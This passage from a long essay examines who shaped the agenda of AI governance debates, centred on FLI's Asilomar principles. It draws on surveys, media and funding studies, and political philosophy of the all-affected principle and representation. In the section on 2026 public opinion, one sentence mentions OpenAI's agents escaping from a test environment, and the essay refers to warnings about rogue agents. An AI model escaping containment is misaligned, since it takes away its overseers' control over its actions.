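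Cupać compared how international guidelines deal with gender, which gives a better idea of how their topics were chosen than knowing where they come from. The principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, mention gender once. The two documents that the G7 countries adopted in 2023 do not mention it. UNESCO's recommendation, which applies to 194 states, has a separate policy area on gender that covers pay gaps, stereotypes and women's part in developing AI.

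The bodies with more members seemed to pay more attention to gender, but UNESCO might have covered the subject even with fewer members. Its text is far longer than the OECD's, and the organisation had worked on women's education for decades.

The G20 is a better test, because it includes large countries outside the OECD such as India, Brazil and South Africa. In 2019 it copied the OECD's five principles, including their single mention of gender, though its ministers added a passage about women's and girls' access to technology elsewhere in their statement. The G20 mostly kept the OECD's agenda. The OECD had the advantage of writing the first draft, much as FLI's staff did in 2017, when they drafted a list of principles before the guests arrived.

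### Whom journalists quote

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). About a third of the people and organisations quoted or cited came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Close to 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. Their study predates ChatGPT, and coverage has changed a great deal since governments began to regulate AI and companies began to warn about it.

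Companies had easy access to reporters, but the subject of an article may determine whom the reporter calls. A journalist writing about a new phone will call its manufacturer, which raises the share of industry sources even without any bias towards industry. To reduce that share, editors would probably have to commission different stories as well as find different people to quote.

A quotation also doesn't mean that the speaker chose the subject. Reuters quoted two critics at some length in its report on objections to FLI's pause letter, but they were responding to FLI, and the story existed because FLI had published the letter. A count of sources would still record the report as a success for the critics.

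### Industry in the research

Many AI researchers work for the companies whose products they study. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of the NeurIPS papers they examined had at least one author from industry and 13% had one from Google. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 28% of papers on language technology had at least one industry author, though only 3% had no academic authors. About 20% of the studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* had at least one industry author.

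According to Shrestha and colleagues, Google contributed more than any other institution to research on general methods for fairness. But Carnegie Mellon and Cornell had more first authors, who usually lead the work, so universities seem to have had more say in which questions to ask. However, these counts understate industry's role because they leave out the grants, consulting fees and free computing power that companies give professors.

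In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement about its wider effects on society, good and bad, but let authors write that this did not apply to their work. The opt-out rates offer a rough test of whether employers affect what researchers are willing to discuss. Ashurst and colleagues found that 11% of purely academic papers opted out, compared with 7% of papers written entirely by people in industry. Only eight of those industry papers opted out, so the gap may well be chance, but the figures don't support the idea that company researchers avoid the subject.

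Region also made little difference to how often papers opted out of discussing social effects, with rates of 9% for North America, 11% for Asia and 12% for Europe. A paper's topic mattered far more than where the researchers lived or who paid them. A quarter of theory papers opted out, against 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

The test is limited because a company can influence its researchers long before they write a statement, by deciding which projects to fund and whom to hire. A count of papers misses studies that never began. Authors could also satisfy the rule without saying anything awkward. The average statement was about seven sentences long, and words for benefits were more common than words for harms.

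### Donors, lobbyists and elections

AI safety philanthropy depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, the field's largest charitable funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Researchers it turns down have few other places to seek a grant of similar size, so its judgement of what is important has unusual influence.

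AI ethics also has rich donors. In October 2025 ten foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced they would spend $500 million over five years on a programme called Humanity AI, which covers democracy, education, labour and culture. Omidyar Network's money comes from the founder of eBay, so technology fortunes fund both AI safety and AI ethics.

Grant totals can't show whether donors bought the agenda, though critics sometimes treat such gifts as proof that they did. Donors also look for people who already agree with them, so Moskovitz's money could have persuaded researchers to worry about catastrophe or let those who were already worried work on it full time. Better evidence would be researchers changing subject after a grant, or dropping a subject when the money ran out.

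Meta reported spending about $26 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. The disclosures list the bills and subjects that lobbyists raised, but not how much was spent on each. Much of Meta's spending presumably went on older concerns such as privacy, competition and children's safety, so its total is a poor measure of its lobbying on AI.

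Election spending is larger, and it is easier to interpret because the groups say what they want. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025, before the election year began. It opposes candidates who favour strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Much of the money on both sides came from AI companies or their investors.

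## Surveys and experiments on what the wider public wants discussed

Leaving people out of a meeting distorts its agenda less if they would have raised the same subjects as the people who came. Surveys can test this roughly by comparing what experts or influential people say with what everyone else says. The best comparisons cover only Americans, and all date from well after the 2017 Asilomar conference, so they can't show what the public would have wanted from it.

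### The people on Time's list and the American public

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared 330 Americans with the 100 "influencers" on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The list was much more varied than the guest list at Asilomar, with 39% women and 48% people of colour, though 43 of the 100 were founders or chief executives and 11 were billionaires. The researchers sorted the influencers' statements in Time's interviews into hopes and fears, rather than questioning them directly. They recruited the public sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and it roughly matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

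Participants first wrote down their own hopes and fears. They then looked through the influencers' views, and the results include only participants who read the views of at least five influencers. Finally, each participant saw ten random pairs of statements drawn from 20 hopes and 20 fears that influencers had expressed. For each pair, they imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose the statement they wished the money had gone to. Moreira and colleagues combined these votes into a ranking of all 40 statements.

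Lost jobs were the biggest subject for both the public and the influencers. The public mentioned them 144 times, about twice as often as the next theme, progress in medicine and other services. The public also wrote about criminal and exploitative uses of AI, help with dull tasks, and misinformation, especially deepfakes, while the influencers talked about privacy, regulation, innovation and conflict between countries. Some of this difference probably comes from the methods, since people writing a few lines about their fears will think of their own lives, while Time tailored each interview to the influencer's achievements.

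At first glance, the ranking seems to count against FLI's critics. Keeping AI under human oversight came third out of 40 and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" came sixth, while removing bias from hiring software came 30th and protecting data workers in the Global South came 32nd. The people whom the critics want to include ranked "Promote inclusive and democratic AI development" only 33rd.

But broad statements did much better than specific ones. "Ensure AI upholds human and fundamental rights" ranked first, and those rights protect fair hiring, among other things. Avoiding AI that can cause violence came fifth, while avoiding the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th, although an engineered plague could kill more people than almost any other form of violence. The question about money may also have favoured results over procedures, such as putting more young people on advisory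 boards (36th). The concentration of power, one of the critics' main concerns, came ninth.

Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears losing control of AI, while influencers emphasise regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Interviews in a magazine can't establish that motive, and anyone who fears losing control of AI would normally want it regulated. When people used their own words, loss of control was not among the five most common themes. The finding depends heavily on the vote, in which every option came from an influencer.

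Their most useful result for the argument about representation is that the women and people of colour on Time's list had priorities that matched poorly with those of women and people of colour in the public sample. Influencers under 38, academics and non-billionaires were closer to the public as a whole. This mismatch among women and people of colour is the gap between descriptive and substantive representation that Pitkin described. If it holds up, inviting more women from the top of the industry would make a conference look more like the population without bringing in what most women worry about. However, the groups are small, and the paper contradicts itself on whether men or women were more hopeful, so its results by sex need confirmation.

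### Experts and the public on the same questions

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). It found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 conferences, on subjects from business to ethics. Pew weighted the public sample to match the population, but it had no reliable figures for the makeup of the AI profession, so the experts' answers represent only those who replied.

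About 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the two groups were closer on specific worries (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 2025).

| Extremely or very concerned about | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
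| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Lost jobs | 25% | 56% |

If experts worry about bias as much as the public does, as the equal figures suggest, then the public's exclusion from Asilomar is a poor explanation for why FLI's 23 principles don't mention discrimination. Likelier explanations are FLI's choice of experts or its rule that at least 90% had to approve each principle. Expert opinion may also have changed between 2017 and 2024.

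The two groups disagreed most about jobs. The experts were less worried than the public about employment in general, and most were not very concerned, even though they were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry about AI was lost jobs, including his own. Nobody in his position was at Asilomar when the panel discussed retraining truck drivers.

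Pew's results also offer some evidence on whether having more women in the field would change its priorities. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The women were also far more worried about bias, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information. In the general public, men and women differed little on most specific worries. The Asilomar conference, which was 81% male, could therefore have ended up with a different agenda if it had included equal numbers of men and women, even if every guest was an expert. Part of the gap between male and female experts may come from the work they do, since women may be more common at conferences on ethics than at technical ones.

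Experts' answers also differed by employer. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working for companies. Too few Black and Hispanic experts replied for Pew to report their answers separately. About three quarters of all the experts thought the people who design AI take white people's views into account at least somewhat well, but only about a quarter thought the same about Black or Hispanic people's views.

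None of the worries Pew reported was about extinction or loss of control, so its survey can't show whether experts and the public disagree about those risks, which are FLI's main subject.

### American opinion in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, pollsters were asking the public directly about extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults in the same month. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Americans now share the fear that Gebru and her co-authors associated with longtermists, but they care just as much about jobs.

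Labow (2026) reports that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center (2026) also found that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society.

The autumn polls do not prove that FLI spoke for the public in 2017. They followed warnings about rogue AI agents, calls from company leaders for a slowdown, and years of campaigning, some of it by FLI. People may worry about extinction because FLI and its allies kept raising it, in which case their agreement is partly a product of the agenda setting that critics complain about. Another possibility is that they worry because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which would mean FLI was early. The polls do not show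 which explanation is correct.

Party politics has also had an effect. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Alarming news alone would probably have raised concern in both groups. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is a plausible reason why concern did not rise among conservatives.

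Differences among other groups do not always support the critics' case. In January 2026, women, white voters, over-65s and Democrats were more likely to say that AI use was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. A meeting with more non-white Americans might therefore have been less cautious than one with fewer. There is little evidence on income. Moreira and colleagues instead asked how much training people's jobs required, and found that people in occupations requiring the most training were less hopeful about AI than the rest.

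The same may be true of regions. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Moreira and colleagues cite research that contrasts Indians' optimism with Western scepticism. If a conference had invited people from around the world in proportion to population, it might have spent more time on how to share AI's benefits and less on catastrophe. That would have changed the agenda, but it would not necessarily have led to the stronger powers to halt AI that Blue and Hogan want.

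Americans do not agree on who should oversee AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Yet in an earlier Fox News poll, the most common choice for overseer was the industry itself (28%), just ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%).

### Whether warnings of extinction distract readers

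Critics of the pause letter argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the results that look best.

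One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be, depending on the experiment.

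| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
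| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses tested, since testing dozens will produce some positive results by chance. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they distracted people from immediate harm, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from zero.

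The exception is the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05) and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Half the people in the second experiment were British, so the result may reflect a difference between the two countries, but chance is a simpler explanation.

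People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but rated the two as roughly equal in impact. They may have used the top of the scale for anything serious, since it's hard to believe they think human extinction would matter about as much as biased software.

The experiments have a weakness that favours the negative result. Distraction means that one concern replaces another, but people who rate each danger separately can rate them all highly. A ranking would be a stricter test. Hoes and Gilardi asked for one in the first two experiments, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Participants also read only five short items, once, before giving their opinions, and years of headlines might have a different effect.

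The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the study as proof that "the claim simply is not true". In a press release from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring" at the expense of present problems, which is closer to what they tested.

Campaigners who care only about extinction may still have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to press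 for AI regulation, so they were looking for effective messages.

### Legislators, journalists and funders

A person can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation has a limited budget, so more attention to one subject can mean less for another. But a dramatic warning may also persuade a parliament to hold more hearings on AI in total. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about funding or regulators' attention.

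In these results, extinction warnings did not make voters care less about discrimination, so they did not give politicians less reason to act on it by changing voters' concerns. If the warnings do distract politicians, they would have to do so more directly, for instance through advisers, lobbyists and summits.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024) points out that politicians discussed the risk of extinction from AI in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is much less clear whether this pushed other issues off the political agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee listed cyberattacks,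 child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term dangers, but not discrimination.

The same paper argues that neither side of this debate deals properly with harm in the Global South, and mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before chatbots existed. On this view, ending talk of extinction would not by itself put Kenya's problems on the agenda, because the present harms that would be discussed instead also come from a list drawn up mostly in rich countries.

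Journalists gave the critics space as well. In 2023 the scientific journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today, and a week later the Washington Post ran a dismissive article about students' interest in the subject. Like the Reuters report on the pause letter, both were responses to warnings about extinction. They brought present harms into the news, but partly as one side of a quarrel, which helps a victim of biased software less than an investigation of the software would.

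The foundations behind Humanity AI announced it two and a half years after the pause letter, so money was still available for work on present harms. Nobody knows how much they would have given without the letter.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds gaps between them. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment may have caused the worries about extinction. It treats another version more favorably, in which technology executives become prominent, resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, and grants that this could distract from present harms. The paper summarizes the dispute fairly, but settling it would require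 counting hearings, articles or grants on discrimination before and after a burst of warnings, and estimating what the numbers would have been without the warnings.

### How a poll sets its own agenda

People who answer a poll can respond only to the topics it raises. The priorities Ortutay and Sanders list from the AP-NORC poll are human control, workers, the environment, the economy, innovation and competition with China. Neither discrimination nor privacy is among them, so the results don't show how many people would have ranked either above human control.

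A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* shows how much survey results depend on the answers offered. Asked what concerned them most as AI improves, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose lost jobs, so more than half chose a concern about electricity. When Moreira and colleagues let people answer in their own words, lost jobs came first by a wide margin, and electricity appeared only as part of a broader theme about irresponsible use. Anger over data centres had grown by the time of the Politico poll, but offering two options about electricity must also have raised the share who chose it.

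Even on the speed of AI, poll results depend on the answers offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 16% were not sure, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In the AP-NORC poll seven months later, nearly everyone chose one of three definite answers. The share saying "too fast" was almost identical, but 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". Some of the increase in those two answers probably came from people with no firm opinion. Quinnipiac instead asked what companies should do, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. These results make public support for FLI's pause letter look stronger than the other two polls do.

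Mentioning a rival country can change which age groups favour caution about AI. In a Fox News poll, over-65s were more likely than under-30s to say that AI was moving too fast. But in an earlier Fox News poll, which offered a choice between careful development and rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China", over-65s were less likely than under-30s to choose careful development. Campaigners for and against a slowdown could each accurately cite one of these polls as evidence that older voters are on their side.

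Figures for fear of extinction vary for similar reasons. Two weeks before Quinnipiac published its 73%, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Neither figure shows how much this fear matters to people compared with their other fears. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between two dangers, and 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, against 33% who were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Readers who saw only the 73% would think the public shared FLI's priorities, but they might conclude the opposite if they saw only the answers to this second question.

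Open questions avoid some of these problems. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how AI researchers use surveys, includes a trial questionnaire that asks people how "existing" AI systems could put them at risk and what stories they have heard from others. It also asks what AI system they would create with a magic wand, and how it might hurt someone. But the word "existing" steers people away from superintelligence, just as a question about human survival steers them towards it.

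People answering polls also give little weight to drawbacks that the question doesn't mention. In the Politico poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards for AI companies did mention a drawback, and 86% still supported the standards "even if it slows down AI development". But to most people, slower development is a vaguer drawback than an extra $5 a month.

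Finally, a representative poll weights each group by its size, however badly AI affects that group. FLI left out data workers, who came 32nd in the ranking by Moreira and colleagues. Most of them live outside the United States, so even a perfectly representative survey of Americans would leave most of them out too.

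## Arguments over who should set the agenda

Polls count everyone equally, but FLI's critics mostly appeal to a different standard of fairness, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Philosophers have debated this standard for decades, and it is harder to apply to an agenda than to an ordinary vote.

### A say for everyone affected

The argument against a closed meeting has two premises: people should have a say in decisions that affect their important interests, and choosing which dangers of AI to study, fund and regulate affects the interests of nearly everyone. If both are true, a small group that makes this choice alone wrongs everyone else.

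*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) bases it on the intuition that people without a say are subject to forces they can barely control. *Democratising AI* (2023) applies it to decisions about whether, how and by whom AI should be used, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as wanting the governance of advanced AI to be "widely and fairly shared".

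The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted in 1970 that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he saw that it had odd results. People who pay more tax could claim more votes because they have more at stake. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections.

Robert Goodin, another political theorist, found a deeper problem in 2007. If only the people whom a decision actually affects have the right to vote on it, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with a council choosing between a project that would change only A's life and an alternative that would change only B's. Under this rule, A should be the only voter if the project wins, and B should be the only voter if the alternative wins.

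If everyone whom any of the options could affect gets a vote, whoever writes the list of options also decides who can vote. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone with interests at stake in "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda".

Goodin's broad rule suits disputes about agenda setting better than the narrower one, which denies people a say over the agenda if their concerns are not already on it. Suppose a foundation is choosing between two proposals for research on controlling advanced AI. Neither would change the life of a woman in Nairobi who filters violent text for a chatbot company, so under the narrower rule she has no claim to a say. She would have had one if somebody had proposed a study of her working conditions.

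Goodin's version of the principle also leads him to conclude that, ideally, the world should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere", though he admits that this is not practical. Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle in order to decide who belongs in which decision-making group, and Goodin's version draws no boundaries at all. It doesn't identify a second-best option either. If humanity as a whole can't decide something, it doesn't follow that a country should decide it rather than a town. Similarly, an organiser with 150 seats can't use it to choose whom to invite, because it implies only that any possible guest list is too short.

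Goodin sees no harm in including people with no stake, since their random votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic. If a thousand people with a stake vote alongside a million without one, the million may vote out of prejudice or a mistaken idea of their interests, and the thousand lose control of their own affairs. Data workers ranked low in Moreira and colleagues' survey of Americans, so a worldwide vote might not help the woman in Nairobi much.

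One solution, which Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*, is to give more weight to people with more at stake. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake by how much better the best possible outcome would be for them than the worst. By this measure, the stakes in a faulty benefits system fall mainly on claimants, so they would get most of the say over benefits software. Almost everyone alive has a huge stake in avoiding extinction, so AI researchers would get no special say over that risk.

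A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom an authority can command. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. FLI can't command anyone, so this principle gives the public no claim to a seat at its meetings, though it does give Californians a claim to a say when their legislature endorses what an FLI meeting produced.

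Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a "democratic tripwire". When people's important interests suffer and they have no influence over the cause, something may be wrong and somebody should investigate. This seems about right for the Asilomar principles. The absence of data workers and benefit claimants was a good reason to check the principles for gaps, but it did not prove that they were bad or that FLI had no right to meet.

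### People who do not exist yet

Longtermists often argue on behalf of people who cannot attend any meeting because they haven't been born. Tännsjö sets out the difficulty that such people pose for the all-affected principle:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people cannot take part.
4. So the principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

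Some philosophers have tried to avoid the third premise by proposing that parliaments reserve seats for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö rejects this because future people could never hold those representatives to account. Goodin is more sympathetic. Societies appoint guardians for children and others who cannot act for themselves, and a good guardian must know the person's interests and be willing to act on them. Parents can do this fairly well for the next generation, but nobody is that close to people living a thousand years from now, and nobody has appointed longtermists as their guardians.

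Tännsjö denies the second premise instead. A major policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so after about three centuries nobody alive would have been born if their ancestors had chosen a different policy. A person born in 2400 can't say that a policy made her worse off if she would not have existed without it, at least if her life is worth living. Tännsjö applies this even to careless disposal of nuclear waste, which he thinks would be wrong because it would reduce total wellbeing, not because it would harm any particular future person.

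If Tännsjö is right, the all-affected principle gives everyone alive today a say over the risk of extinction and gives longtermists no extra say on behalf of future people. Longtermists can still argue that losing the whole future would be a catastrophe, but as one moral view among several. Many people will find the nuclear waste example hard to accept, however, and may conclude that Tännsjö's idea of "affecting" someone is too narrow. They would then need to answer his first argument, because the principle would again require giving a say to people who cannot have one.

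### What outsiders know

Excluded people may also be worth inviting for what they know. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, quotes a textbook definition of standpoint theory, which holds that what people know depends partly on their place in society, that marginalised people are better placed to learn some things, and that research should take account of both. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) traces the theory to Marxism and the women's liberation movement.

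Táíwò's main example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents reported that it was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and produced a report on lead that left out two contaminated samples. The residents were right, but they needed experts to identify the problem and prove it. They recruited outside scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to neighbours and exposed the report as false.

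Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes two ways such knowledge goes to waste. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe a speaker less than they should because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because society has no concept for it. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before women had a name for it. Someone rejected for a job by hiring software may be in a similar position if she doesn't know that software rejected her, or has never heard that software can be biased.

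Inviting people solves neither problem by itself. Other participants can ignore a speaker, and someone who lacks a concept for what happened to her may not raise it in a two-minute comment. The women who named sexual harassment did so by comparing their experiences over a longer time.

Hélène Landemore, who advocates citizens' assemblies on AI, argues more generally in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason* that how well a group solves problems depends partly on its members' ability and partly on how differently they think. Nobody can predict which ways of thinking future political problems will require, so she considers including everyone, or a random sample of everyone, a sensible way to get a useful mixture. She argues that a large, varied group can outperform a small group of the most able people.

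She draws on a 2004 theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, each person searches for a better solution until they get stuck, and someone else continues from there. No individual always finds the best solution, but for every inferior solution there is someone who can improve on it. Under these and a few other conditions, a large enough random group will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best individuals.

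The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem in 2014 as a misuse of mathematics. She gave a counterexample to the original statement and argued that a corrected version is trivial. A big enough random group contains every type of problem solver, so by assumption it never gets stuck. The "best" group, drawn from an enormous population, consists of copies of the single best solver, who all get stuck in the same place. The theorem therefore compares a group that has every skill to one person repeated many times. The varied group's win is unsurprising and has little bearing on real experts, who are not copies of each other.

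Landemore's argument does not need the theorem, since it is plausible that similar people make similar mistakes. A more serious problem is that everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees on which solutions are better. FLI and its critics disagree about which are better, because they would rank the same AI harms differently.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an older result, has some of the same limits. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters rarely satisfy these conditions and that experts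 could use the same theorem to justify voting only among themselves. The theorem also requires a correct answer, so people who favour democracy because they doubt that moral questions have one cannot easily use it.

If 149 people voted independently and each was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time, so a bigger meeting would gain almost nothing. But guests who trained together, work for the same few employers and read the same blogs are far from independent. An organiser would improve the group's judgement more by inviting people with different sources of information than by doubling the number of guests.

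### When shared traits matter

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge answered the title question of her 1999 article, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, with "a contingent 'yes'". She thought descriptive representation had costs. It can suggest that all women share an essential nature and that men cannot speak for them. People may also watch a representative less closely because she resembles them. Choosing members for their traits can mean choosing less able ones, though Mansbridge thought this risk was much smaller when selectors could pick from many qualified candidates than when they used a lottery.

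She thought the benefits could outweigh these costs in four situations. When a group distrusts outsiders, its members may speak more frankly to someone like themselves. When a group's interests are not yet clear, a representative from the group is more likely to respond well to unforeseen issues. Such representation can also show that members of a group are fit to govern when others have long denied it, and it can make institutions more legitimate to people they once excluded.

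Her example of an unforeseen issue is from 1993, when the US Senate was about to renew a design patent for an emblem containing the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black senator, had not campaigned on the subject, and no voter had asked her about it. She objected so forcefully that the Senate reversed itself.

AI fits this second situation well. Few people in 2017 had a settled view on chatbots that pretend to be human or on companies training models with their writing, so organisers could not have collected the public's opinions beforehand. Someone who shared the relevant experience might have noticed such a problem as soon as it came up. But the trait has to match the problem, so Mansbridge's argument gives an organiser more reason to invite a content moderator to discuss content moderation than a female executive to speak for women in general.

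Táíwò worries about this kind of substitution. A freelance journalist called Helen once offered him a story about a poor Black neighbourhood because he is Black and she isn't. But he was a professor and hadn't grown up in such a neighbourhood either. The advantages that separated him from its residents had also put him in touch with Helen. US immigration law favoured skilled workers such as his parents, and he contrasts the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who hold advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day.

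He calls the result "elite capture", meaning that a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. In Flint, for example, Darnell Earley, the emergency manager in charge during the switch to river water, was African-American, like many of the residents the water poisoned. Táíwò wants people to spend less effort deferring to whoever is already in the room and more effort building new rooms, as the residents of Flint did with the scientists. He does not conclude that institutions should stop inviting people from marginalised groups, and he accepts that such a guest may well know more than the others present.

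### Expertise, speed and authority

The argument for letting experts set the agenda also starts from knowledge. Some questions about AI have right answers, such as whether a model can deceive the people testing it, and some people are much more likely than others to find those answers. Mistakes could do great harm and the technology is moving fast, so there may be no time to teach everyone else the subject. On this view, the people who understand the danger should decide what to discuss, at least until the danger is under control.

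Siddarth, in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, calls the supposed choice between progress, participation and safety a trilemma. She writes that cautious technocrats sacrifice participation for safety, while enthusiasts for participation sacrifice progress. She thinks society needs all three. The choice is less stark than it looks, since the residents' board in Cambridge took four months over a technical dispute, while the world has been arguing about Asilomar's agenda for nearly ten years. The need for speed is a good reason for a laboratory not to hold a public vote before it shuts down a dangerous model, but a much weaker reason to keep the public away from a conference on long-term principles.

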